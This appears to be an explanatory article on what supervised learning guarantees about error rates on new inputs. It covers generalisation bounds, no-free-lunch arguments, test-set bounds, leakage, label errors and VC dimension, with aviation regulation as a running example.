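# What training on labelled examples guarantees about a model's behaviour on new inputs

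## Training on labelled examples and what a guarantee can say

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program finds a rule for turning inputs into outputs by fitting examples whose correct outputs are already known. It produces spam filters and programs that read handwritten digits. The rule is useful for inputs that nobody has labelled yet, and anyone who relies on it there wants some reason to expect it to be right. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of such reasons. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) traces the field back to Russia in the 1960s. The theory also has practical uses. For example, the European aviation regulator asks developers of learned components for the kind of bounds it provides.

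### How training works

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of predicting whether a mango on a market stall is good from its colour and softness, each a number between 0 and 1. The input is the mango's colour and softness. The label is the verdict on a mango that somebody has bought and eaten. A labelled example is an input with its label. A model is a function from inputs to labels. In the simplest case, it is a straight line across the square of possible mangoes, with "good" on one side and "bad" on the other. Three adjustable numbers determine the line: a weight for colour, a weight for softness and a constant. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and the constant, and predicts "good" if the score is positive.

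Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is on an example, which the field calls the loss. Counting mistakes is the obvious choice and a poor one for this purpose, because a tiny change to a weight usually changes no verdict at all and so gives no hint which way to move. Practitioners use a smoother substitute. One that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) covers is the hinge loss: write y = +1 for a good mango and y = −1 for a bad one, and the loss is 1 − y × score, or zero if that comes out negative. An algorithm named stochastic gradient descent then picks a labelled example at random, works out how the loss on it changes with each adjustable number (the gradient), and moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

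new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η is the step size. Suppose all three numbers start at zero and the algorithm picks a good mango with colour 0.8 and softness 0.6. The score is 0 and the loss is 1. With η = 0.1, the step adds 0.08 to the colour weight, 0.06 to the softness weight and 0.1 to the constant. The score for this mango rises to 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.8. The same step may raise the loss on another mango, so the algorithm keeps picking examples, usually going over the same data many times, until the average loss stops falling. Engineers train neural networks the same way, but with millions or billions of weights instead of three and a boundary far more flexible than a line.

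Correctness here means only agreement with the labels. If the person who tasted the mangoes likes them unripe and labels those as good, the trained model accurately detects unripe mangoes.

### The error rate and the gap

Any claim about mangoes that nobody has tried yet needs a population: the source of inputs and labels that the claim is about, together with how often each kind of case turns up. Formally it is a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y). The error rate of a model h is the probability that h is wrong on a new pair from that source:

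R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D

The training error is the share of the m training examples that h gets wrong:

T(h) = (number of training examples with h(x) ≠ y) / m

The generalisation gap is R(h) − T(h). If the mango line misjudges 20 of 1,000 training mangoes and would misjudge 5% of all the mangoes the stall sells, then T is 0.02, R is 0.05 and the gap is 0.03. We can compute T from the training data but can't compute R, because that would take the whole population.

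*Patterns, predictions, and actions* writes a model's error rate on new inputs, R, as its training error, T, plus the gap between the two: R = T + (R − T). The book uses this tautology to split the task into reducing the training error and then controlling the gap. A small gap alone doesn't make a model good, because a model that returns the same answer for every input has a training error close to its error rate and is almost always useless.

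Sometimes no model can reach a low error rate. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, every rule is wrong for at least 40% of people of that height. Labels can also be wrong, as when someone marks a legitimate email as spam. R measures how often a model disagrees with the population's labels, including the wrong ones.

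The link between T and R is an assumption about where the examples came from. Each must be drawn from D, which will also produce the new cases, and no draw may influence another. Statisticians call this "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. For a poll of American voters, it would mean repeatedly picking one voter uniformly at random from everyone eligible, and real polls fall short as soon as some of those picked are unreachable or decline to answer. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf accept the assumption for handwritten digits collected from many writers. They reject it for drug discovery, where laboratory tests are so expensive that chemists test only hand-picked compounds, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample. Theorists mostly take the assumption as given, but it is a large one. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, says that without some such assumption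 "we would be dead in the water". If the model is used on a different population from the one that supplied its data, which the field calls distribution shift, the guarantees below do not apply as they stand.

### Reading a guarantee term by term

With independent draws in place, a typical guarantee runs: with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is below ε. In symbols,

P[ |R(h) − T(h)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

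The tolerance ε (epsilon) is how far apart the two error figures may lie, and δ (delta) is the chance that the training sample was misleading. The probability at the front is over the draw of the training set, since R already includes the chance of an error on a new input. Suppose a thousand teams each buy their own random batch of mangoes and train their own model. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, we should expect at least 950 of them to have a training error within two percentage points of their model's error rate. The rest have misleading samples and may see no sign of this in their data. A team with a training error of 1% can therefore state, at 95% confidence, that its model's error rate is at most 3%. The 95% describes how reliably the procedure gives a correct bound across training sets, not the probability that this particular model meets the bound, because the finished model's error rate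 is fixed.

A smaller ε or δ requires more examples, and how many more depends on how the team chose h. If the model was fixed before anyone looked at the data, T is an average of independent trials and quickly gets close to R as the number of examples grows. But training selects a model for doing well on the same examples used to calculate T, so T tends to make the model look better than it is. The standard remedy, as Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, is to prove that T and R are within ε of each other simultaneously for every model that training could have returned. Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework for such results is called "probably approximately correct" learning, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

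The usual theorems hold for every D, so the user need not know what the population looks like. They also do not limit how large T can be. If the straight line is a bad model of mangoes, the theorems guarantee only that it will probably fit the training data badly too.

### Why the examples alone never suffice

A bound on the gap doesn't guarantee that training will find a good model, and labelled data alone can't guarantee it either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, show why with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, and whether it is tasty depends only on these three features, so there are 2³ = 8 possible bowls. Somebody labels six of them, all "not tasty", which leaves, say, the two that are both hot and bright. Four functions agree with all six labels, one for each way of labelling the remaining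 two. The table shows how many mistakes each of two learners makes on the unlabelled bowls under each function.

| True labels of the two missing bowls | Learner predicts "not tasty" for both | Learner predicts "not tasty", then "tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty, not tasty | 0 | 1 |
| not tasty, tasty | 1 | 0 |
| tasty, not tasty | 1 | 2 |
| tasty, tasty | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two possible predictions also average one mistake in two. On this average, a learner that sees six bad bowls in a row and predicts a bad seventh does no better than one that predicts a good seventh, even though the six look like strong evidence.

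With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already labelled, k^(n−m) functions fit the data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that these functions split evenly among the k labels at every unlabelled input. This leads to the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in several versions in the 1990s. According to the theorem, when there are two labels, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on inputs outside its training set, averaged uniformly over all possible ways of labelling the inputs.

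The weak point is the uniform average. Weighing all labellings equally assumes that the label of one bowl carries no information about the label of any other, and under that assumption learning fails, as expected. Sterkenburg and Grünwald raise this objection and see no reason to accept the assumption. Wolpert does not defend it as a description of reality either. In his later *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he treats the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions. On his account, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets, and knowing that real problems are not uniform is not enough to determine which algorithm suits them.

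A weaker version makes no claim about the average and is much harder to dismiss. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some population on which it does badly although another algorithm would do well. The proof uses the same count. Let all inputs be equally likely and let the training set cover at most half of them. Averaged over all labellings, the error is one half on the uncovered inputs and so at least one quarter over all inputs. Some labelling must then give an error of at least a quarter, and an algorithm that outputs that labelling, whatever the data, makes no mistakes on it. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) extends the argument to show that for any learner there is a task with a flawless solution on which the learner has at least a one-in-ten chance of returning a model with an error rate of 10% or more. The assumption that all inputs are equally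 likely matters here. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) repeats a common complaint that real inputs are nothing like that, and if a few kinds of input make up most of the population, a training set soon covers most of the inputs that turn up.

Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a preference among the functions that fit its training data equally well. Suppose at most one of the three oatmeal features matters. The six labels rule out temperature, colour and smell, which leaves only the function "never tasty", so neither missing bowl is tasty. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at most one feature matters, which did not come from the six bowls.

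A general preference for small families of functions does not replace such knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues take the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, and three observations: f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function f(x) = x fits these and gives f(0) = 0. The function f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) also fits, but gives f(0) = 9. Most people find the second contrived, but each belongs to a family of exactly 361 functions, so a preference for small families gives no reason to choose one over the other. A good track record on past learning problems does not settle the choice either, because those problems are themselves only examples. The same counting argument applies to the sequence of problems, so the past ones leave the next as open as the six bowls left the seventh.

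Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that learning guarantees are compatible with this result because many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a family of models that the user chooses, and the guarantee is relative to that family. If the family suits the problem, the method will probably find a nearly best member of it. The user has to argue that the family is suitable. The theorem also doesn't rule out measuring a model's error rate once the model exists, since fresh independent draws from the population give an estimate with no assumption about the shape of the true function.

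### Four claims a user may want

The error rate describes the average case, and independent draws from the population of use are enough to support it. It does not guarantee the same accuracy for every group within that population, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) illustrate in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. In their example, a doctor gives each patient a predicted range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the range is right for 95% of patients overall. It could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if that group makes up no more than 5% of patients.

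A claim about a subgroup solves that problem but is harder to establish. If only the average error is known, a group's error rate can be as high as the average divided by the group's share of the population. An average error of 5% thus allows 50% in a group that makes up a tenth of all cases. Guaranteeing at most 5% in every group of that size from the average alone requires an average of at most 0.5%. For prediction ranges like the doctor's, Barber and colleagues prove that no method valid for all populations can do essentially better than lowering the average in this way if its guarantee must hold for every conceivable group of a given size. Naming the groups beforehand helps. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives procedures for large groups fixed in this way, though some finer-grained guarantees are impossible without further assumptions. The under-25s are then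 treated as a smaller population with its own error rate, and the claim needs enough labelled examples drawn independently from that group.

A patient wants a guarantee about one input, her own combination of age, history and symptoms. That exact combination has probably never appeared in the data, and the data can't rule out a jump in the true relation at that point. Where measurements vary continuously, ranges that held with 95% probability at almost every individual input, for every population, would have to be infinitely long on average. A useful guarantee for one patient therefore needs an assumption about how labels vary from one input to another. One such assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar patients respond similarly, though the guarantee is then approximate and improves as data accumulate. Another is that the true rule belongs to a known family. *Proofs as Explanations*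 (2025) studies when one can certify a label under this second assumption, which requires every rule in the family that fits the data to agree at that input. For example, suppose a straight line separates good mangoes from bad ones when they are plotted by colour and softness. A mango inside the triangle formed by three good ones must then be good, because any line that keeps all three corners on one side keeps the whole triangle there too.

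*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that AI systems should aim for exact learning, which means being correct on every input, above all in mathematics, science and engineering. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many labelled examples it would take to certify that a model is correct on every input. If an input consists of n yes/no entries, there are 2^n possible inputs, and for each one there is a function that differs from the correct function only on that input. A labelled example rules out only one of these functions, so if the model could be any of them, certification takes all 2^n examples, which is more than a trillion for n = 40.

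A family of models needs only slightly more capacity than the right function requires to include models that pass the checks but are wrong on other inputs. In circuits at least two layers deep, built from gates that fire when a weighted sum reaches a threshold, one extra gate is enough. For an idealised transformer, the type of network behind current language models, it takes one extra attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in the input) and six extra coordinates in its internal representation. Tolerating a small percentage of errors makes certification easier but can allow a huge number of failures, since 1% of 2^40 inputs is about eleven billion. In Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's experiments, transformers trained to recognise correct binary additions made no errors in extensive checks, but some of them then failed on a larger test set, often on different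 inputs from one another.

Claims about every input therefore have to rest on something besides sampled examples. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, suggests formal verification (mathematical proof about the system itself) for worst-case guarantees, and lists sampling among the ways to check probabilistic ones. A proof of correctness needs access to the model's internals and an exact statement of what the right output is. Nobody has written such a statement for judging whether a mango is good, although one for binary addition takes a single line.

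## Bounding the error rate with a held-out test set

A held-out test set consists of labelled examples from the population that played no part in training or in any other choice about the model. Anyone who has one can calculate an upper bound on the finished model's error rate, regardless of the model's internals or how it was produced. The calculation takes one line, but getting suitable examples is much harder.

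### From a population to a test result

Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe how the Austrian inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA audits products that use machine learning. An audit needs a written definition of the population, covering where and how the product operates, which inputs are technically acceptable, and how to draw cases from the population, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test. In their example, a detector of scratches in the paint of metal parts, the definition would specify the machine that makes the parts, the permitted sizes and colours, and the resolution of the photographs. The typical mistakes that the auditors list include training and testing a product meant for all of Europe only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

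How the test cases are drawn determines what the score means. Suppose 80% of the parts a factory makes are blue and 20% are red. A simple random sample of its output will have roughly the same mix. If the detector is right on 80% of that sample, then 80% is a fair estimate of its accuracy in production, but it may be right on every blue part and wrong on every red one. A stratified sample instead takes a fixed number of parts of each colour. If the numbers are equal, an accuracy of 80% means that the detector is right on at least 60% of the red parts in the sample, because the blue parts can contribute at most 50 percentage points. To estimate accuracy in production from this sample, the tester has to weight each colour's score by its share of output. A random sample is the simplest choice for a claim about the factory's whole output, but a stratified sample is better for a claim about red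 parts, since 100 parts drawn at random would include only about 20 red ones.

The developer then freezes the model, including any processing of the inputs and the score at which the detector reports a scratch. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes the test as a game between a learner and a verifier. The learner commits to a model without any knowledge of the test examples, and the verifier then draws them and counts the errors. The auditors also want the pass mark fixed in advance. If the test must show more than 90% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, 94 correct answers out of 100 are not enough, because a model that is only 90% accurate would do at least that well in about 12% of samples. The same 94% on 200 cases is enough, because that probability drops to about 3%.

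### Two ways to compute the bound

Suppose the model makes k errors on n test cases. Because the model no longer changes, each case is an independent trial in which it errs with probability R, where R is its error rate on the population. The number of errors therefore behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The observed error rate k/n may be lower than R by chance, so a bound on R has to allow for that.

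Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives a simple formula. Write X for the number of errors, and ask how likely X/n is to fall short of R by t or more. For any positive number λ, this happens exactly when e^(−λX) is at least e^(−λn(R−t)). Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Hence

P[X/n ≤ R − t] ≤ e^(λn(R−t)) × (mean of e^(−λX))

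Since the cases are independent, the mean on the right is a product of n equal factors, each 1 − R + R·e^(−λ). Hoeffding proved that such a factor is never more than e^(−λR + λ²/8). Putting this in cancels R and leaves e^(n(λ²/8 − λt)), which is smallest when λ = 4t:

P[X/n ≤ R − t] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

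R ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 200 errors in 10,000 cases at 95% confidence, the square root is 0.012 and the bound is about 3.2%. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), which bounds R from both sides and gives an upper bound of 3.4%.

The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works with the coin-toss probabilities themselves. If the error rate were r, the chance of k or fewer errors would be

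Bin(k, n, r) = Σ C(n, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, …, k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of n. The bound is the largest r for which this chance is still at least δ. In the example it is about 2.25%. A model with that error rate would make 225 errors on average and 200 or fewer only 5% of the time, and for any higher rate 200 errors would be more surprising still. The bound can be too low only if the error count lands in the bottom 5% of what the true rate produces, and this happens in at most 5% of tests.

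The two results differ because Hoeffding's formula also has to cover error rates near one half, where the observed share of errors varies most by chance. On 10,000 cases, that share has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points if R is 50%, but only 0.14 points if R is 2%. The exact bound accounts for this difference. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) describes it as tight among bounds of this kind, so there is little reason to use anything else when the outcome is either right or wrong. Hoeffding's formula is still useful for rough planning, and it also applies to losses that take any value between 0 and 1.

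Langford warns against a third calculation that many people use, which takes the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations estimated from the same data. When the model makes no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, however few cases were tested.

The exact bound works for any yes/no outcome. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) uses it for a safety claim about a system in motion. The method computes a region that the system should stay inside, samples new scenarios, and counts how many leave the region.

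### Rare failures

If the model makes no errors on the n test cases, the sum above has only one term, (1 − r)^n. Setting it equal to δ gives the bound 1 − δ^(1/n), a closed form that *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) derives. This bound is always slightly less than ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost 3, so the bound is about 3/n. Showing that a model errs at most once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 test cases without an error, and showing that it errs at most once in a billion takes about three billion. With Hoeffding's formula, the one-in-10,000 claim would require 150 million error-free cases.

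These figures assume no failures. With one failure, the bound is about 4.7/n, so the one-in-10,000 claim needs about 47,000 cases. The formula also assumes that the tester fixed n beforehand, so the tester can't keep adding cases until the bound looks good enough.

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using such bounds in safety engineering, where engineers compare the probability of a dangerous event with a "tolerable hazard rate". The dangerous event has to be rare, but a model error is only one step towards it. Suppose the factory tolerates one missed scratch in a million parts, and a human inspector catches 99% of the scratches that the detector misses. The detector can then miss a scratch in one part in 10,000, so 30,000 test cases without an error would be enough, instead of three million.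 But the 99% must hold for the scratches that the detector misses, and a faint scratch may well escape both the camera and the inspector.

If the bound is too high, Kaindl and Kramer propose that the developers train on more data and estimate the bound again, as often as necessary. This is reasonable as long as each round uses new test cases, because reusing the same ones undermines the guarantee.

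### Choosing among models on the same test set

Suppose a team trains 1,000 models, each with a true error rate of 2.5%, and each model's mistakes fall at random on different cases. On a test set of 10,000 cases, a typical model makes about 250 errors, but the luckiest makes only about 200. If the team picks that model and applies the exact bound as though it had tested no others, it will conclude that the error rate is at most 2.25%, below the true rate of 2.5%. The bound fails because it accounts for chance in the result of one model fixed in advance, not for choosing the best result out of 1,000.

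The usual fix is the Bonferroni correction, in which the team computes each of the 1,000 bounds with δ = 0.05/1,000 instead of 0.05. The chance that at least one bound fails is no greater than the sum of their separate chances of failure, so all 1,000 hold together with 95% confidence. For a winner with 200 errors, the correction raises Hoeffding's bound from about 3.2% to 4.2% and the exact bound from 2.25% to about 2.6%. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend the same correction for a single model that has to meet several requirements on the same data. For example, separate claims about blue and red parts each need 97.5% confidence if both are to hold with 95%. The team can avoid the correction by choosing the winner on one set of examples, usually called a validation set, and testing only the winner on another.

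Dividing δ by 1,000 works only if the team could have listed the 1,000 models before seeing any test results. In practice, developers look at a score, change the model and test again. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out that each result affects which model they test next, so the number of models that might have been tested grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

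If 1,000 models guess at random between two labels on the same 10,000 test cases, some will by chance be right slightly more than half the time and others slightly less. If the answers of the worse group are then reversed and all 1,000 models vote, the vote will be right on about 60% of the test cases but still only half of new ones. The correction for 1,000 models does not cover the vote, because it is a further model built from the others' scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that, with two labels, the scores of k models on n cases can in the worst case inflate a later model's measured accuracy by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The worst-case inflation is smaller when there are many possible labels.

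Using a fresh test set for every round is the safest remedy, but the number of labelled cases needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Dwork and colleagues show that adding a little random noise to each reported score reduces this growth to roughly the square root of the number of rounds. The noise hides how any single test case affected the score, so it is hard to tailor a model to the test set. They also propose an algorithm named Thresholdout, which hides the test set from developers. It gives an estimate of a model's true accuracy only when the model's results on the training and test data differ, and otherwise just confirms that they are about the same. Developers can query it an enormous number of times as long as they seldom submit a model that has overfitted, here meaning one that does much better on its training data than on new cases.

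Reuse seems to have done far less damage to well-known public test sets than the worst case allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that similarity between models helps to explain this. If 1,000 models make nearly the same mistakes, they have far fewer than 1,000 separate chances to score well by luck. A developer who wants a guarantee still needs the correction or new data.

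### Leakage and dependent cases

Test cases can influence a model even if nobody looks at the scores. Leakage is information that reaches the model during training or testing but will be missing when people use the model. Schweighofer and colleagues recount a well-known case involving a pneumonia-detection model whose data consisted of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The developers first split the images at random, so many patients had X-rays in both the training and evaluation data, and the model could score well by recognising the patient. When later versions of the work split the data by patient, performance dropped.

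Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, checked a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test whether models can tell letters from invoices, forms and other documents. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, often the same form with different entries. Models trained on the collection are 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate on the test pages without a detected match than on the full test set. The unmatched pages do not seem inherently harder, since image models that had never trained on the collection did about as well on them as on the rest. This evidence is imperfect, because two of four language models that read only the pages' text scored more than two points lower on the unmatched pages.

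Shuffling the pages and splitting them again would not help, because the repeats are spread evenly through the collection. A random split gives a fair estimate for further pages from the same archive, repeats included, just as the original split of the X-rays did for further images of the same patients. But most users care about new organisations and new patients, and for those the estimates are wrong. Developers should therefore start by defining the population their claim covers. If the claim is about new patients, they should sample patients and put all of each patient's images on the same side of the split. For document types, they should search for near-duplicates and remove them.

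Some leaks involve no duplicates. A developer who rescales measurements using averages from the whole dataset, or picks the most useful measurements by looking at all of it, has already used the test cases. Splitting the data first and computing everything from the training part prevents this. For predictions about the future, the test cases should also be later than the training cases. In Larson and Leach's collection, the pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and most carry an identification code stamped on them during the litigation. A classifier given only these codes identifies the correct document type for 69% of the test pages. Using the codes therefore raises a model's test score but doesn't help it classify documents from elsewhere, which lack them. To prevent this, developers have to know the data well enough to notice the codes and erase them.

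Treating dependent test cases as independent makes the bound too low, even when nothing has leaked from training. Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames from 100 videos, and the model is either right on every frame of a video or wrong on every frame. If it fails on two videos, it makes 200 errors in 10,000 frames, and the exact formula again gives a bound of 2.25%. But there were only 100 independent trials, and two failures in 100 give a bound of about 6.2%. In such a case, the tester should count videos, and should spend the labelling budget on more videos instead of more frames. Real frames are seldom so alike, so the correct bound lies somewhere between the two figures. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption behind the test-set bound, but in his example of forecasting rain, he accepts it as a reasonable approximation for days that are well separated in time.

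### Wrong labels

Because R counts every disagreement with the labels, wrong labels can push it above or below the model's real error rate. Suppose a model disagrees with 2% of the labels in a population, and 3.3% of the labels are wrong. If the model repeats every wrong label, its real error rate is 5.3%. If it corrects a wrong label every time it disagrees, its real error rate is 1.3%.

The figure of 3.3% comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. For each set, a model predicted the labels of examples it had not trained on, and an algorithm used these predictions to flag suspicious labels. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example that the researchers checked, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them supported it.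 On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and about 6% were wrong in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When experts checked a sample of the ImageNet pictures that the algorithm had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of them, which puts the total nearer 20%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the same set and put the share of incorrect labels at about 12%. Much of the difference between these estimates probably comes from pictures that show several objects. A third of the pictures have more than one valid label in the new version, and the experts in the earlier study counted such pictures as label errors.

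Models can learn to repeat labelling mistakes when the training and test labels come from the same source. Larson and Leach found that about 10.5% of the labels in their document collection are wrong, yet the best published model's predictions differ from only 1.2% of the test labels. The model could hardly match the labels so closely without reproducing most of the errors. One leading model predicted the old, wrong label for 76% of the 1,166 test pages that Larson and Leach relabelled.

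Label errors in a test set affect comparisons between models to varying degrees. Northcutt and colleagues found that removing the errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. On the mislabelled images alone, however, correcting the labels moved the top model to 29th place and the last model to first. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports a bigger effect for systems that turn questions into database queries. Correcting the labels changed the accuracy of 16 such systems by between −7% and +31% in relative terms, and one system rose from 14th place to fifth. Test sets made up of cases that earlier models got wrong are particularly suspect, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that about 41% of the labels in one such test set, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong.

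Checking every label by hand takes a lot of work, so most audits use models to decide which labels people should check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for test questions that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones do. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer key, compared with 3% of the others. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which studies test sets for identifying the meaning of a word in a sentence, recommends having people judge each flagged label independently and settling it by a two-out-of-three rule fixed in advance. It also suggests checking a random sample of unflagged labels to estimate how many errors the flags missed. This sample matters for a bound because, if the tester rechecks only the cases where the model disagreed with the label, corrections can only lower the model's error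 count, and the labels that the model wrongly agreed with stay uncorrected.

A small test set with careful labels can therefore give a tighter bound than a large one with careless labels. If a model disagrees with the labels on 200 of 10,000 cases and 3.3% of the labels are wrong, the tester can only claim that its error rate is at most about 5.6%, which is the exact bound of 2.25% on the disagreement rate plus 3.3%. If the model makes 20 errors on 1,000 cases drawn at random and labelled correctly, the exact bound is about 2.9%. Labellers need written criteria for each category, and even then they miss some errors. Larson and Leach estimated the error rate of their collection from a random sample, and a complete review later found a rate nearly one percentage point higher.

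Holding out labelled examples for a test set leaves fewer for training. Langford notes that for some learning problems, training on the held-out examples as well would have reduced the error rate from one half to zero. Someone with few labelled examples may therefore want to train on all of them and derive the bound from the training data.

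## Bounding the error rate from the training data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to decide which learned components may be used in aircraft and air traffic control. In a 2024 concept paper, it lists the objectives it expects applicants to meet. Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA looks to statistical learning theory for such bounds and gives one formula as an example, but acknowledges that for large models such as neural networks the values are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. Until sharper bounds are available, applicants can instead compute a bound during testing, which requires a large test set in addition to the training data. Under Objective LM-14, they should verify their proposed bounds on the test data.

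EASA has since started to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to the agency's description in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the specifications will require organisations to define where a system operates, use representative data, keep training and test data independent, verify performance and monitor the system in service. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released for comment Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to more techniques and to systems that may run with no human present. The announcements of the two proposals do not mention numerical bounds. In September EASA (2026) suggested that Asian and Pacific aviation authorities ask applicants how they verify that a model generalises, but did not name a method or a figure.

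### Counting the functions

The simplest bound from training data assumes that training can only return one of N functions, all fixed before anyone sees the data. Each function can then have its own Hoeffding bound, with the m training examples in the role of test cases. The Bonferroni correction, which puts δ/N in place of δ, makes all N bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h) ≤ T(h) + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

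Since the correction covers every function that training could have returned, the developer can pick whichever looks best on the training data.

If a computer stores each of the three numbers behind the mango line in 8 bits, there are 2^24 possible lines, about 17 million. With 1,000 training mangoes and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 9.9 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a single line fixed in advance. Choosing among 17 million lines adds only six points because the bound depends on the logarithm of N, the number of possible lines. The bound is much tighter if the chosen line makes no mistakes on the training data. Correcting the bound for error-free tests, ln(1/δ)/m, for the number of possible lines gives (ln N + ln(1/δ))/m, or about 2%.

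A neural network with a million 32-bit weights allows 2^32,000,000 functions. With 1.2 million training examples, roughly the size of the ImageNet training set, the formula gives a gap of about 304 percentage points. Since no error rate exceeds 100%, this bound rules nothing out. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is so loose that guessing would satisfy it.

### VC dimension

Counting stored functions also overstates how many options there are, because many slightly different lines label every mango the same way. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis (1971) instead counted the ways a family of functions can label a given set of examples. A thousand mangoes can be labelled "good" or "bad" in 2^1000 ways, but straight lines can produce at most about a million of those labellings.

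The VC dimension of a family of classifiers, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, it is three. If three points do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate any subset of them from the rest. No set of four points allows this. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three corners. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

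A family with VC dimension d can label m examples in at most (em/d)^d ways, provided that m is at least d. The number of labellings therefore grows like a power of m instead of doubling with each new example. To turn this into a bound, the proof imagines a second sample of m examples from the same population. If a function's training error is far below its error rate, it will probably make many more mistakes on the second sample than on the first, so only the labellings of these 2m examples matter. Vapnik's version of the result is

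R(h) ≤ T(h) + √( (d·(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / m )

EASA prints a slightly simpler expression for the gap, without the 1 and the 4:

gap < √( (d·ln(2m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m )

With 1.2 million examples and 95% confidence, EASA's formula bounds the gap between the error rates on the training data and on new inputs at about 3 percentage points for a VC dimension of 100, 50 points for 92,000 and 85 points for one million. With two equally common labels, a 50-point bound guarantees nothing better than guessing, even if the model makes no training errors. Vapnik's version gives almost the same bound for a dimension of 100 but raises it to 125 points for one million.

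Large networks need a very large number of labelled examples for this bound to be useful. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2019) show in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of a common type of network can grow roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers. The bound depends mostly on the number of examples per unit of VC dimension, and the 3-point gap above required 12,000. At the same ratio, a network with a VC dimension of one million would need 12 billion labelled examples.

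### Networks that can memorise their labels

A better proof cannot make a bound useful if the bound depends only on the family of functions and the number of examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) randomly relabelled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A standard network with 1.6 million weights still learned to reproduce every label, but it was right on only about 10% of test images, the rate expected from guessing. The same network trained on the real labels, without the usual measures against overfitting, also made no training errors but was right on about 86% of test images.

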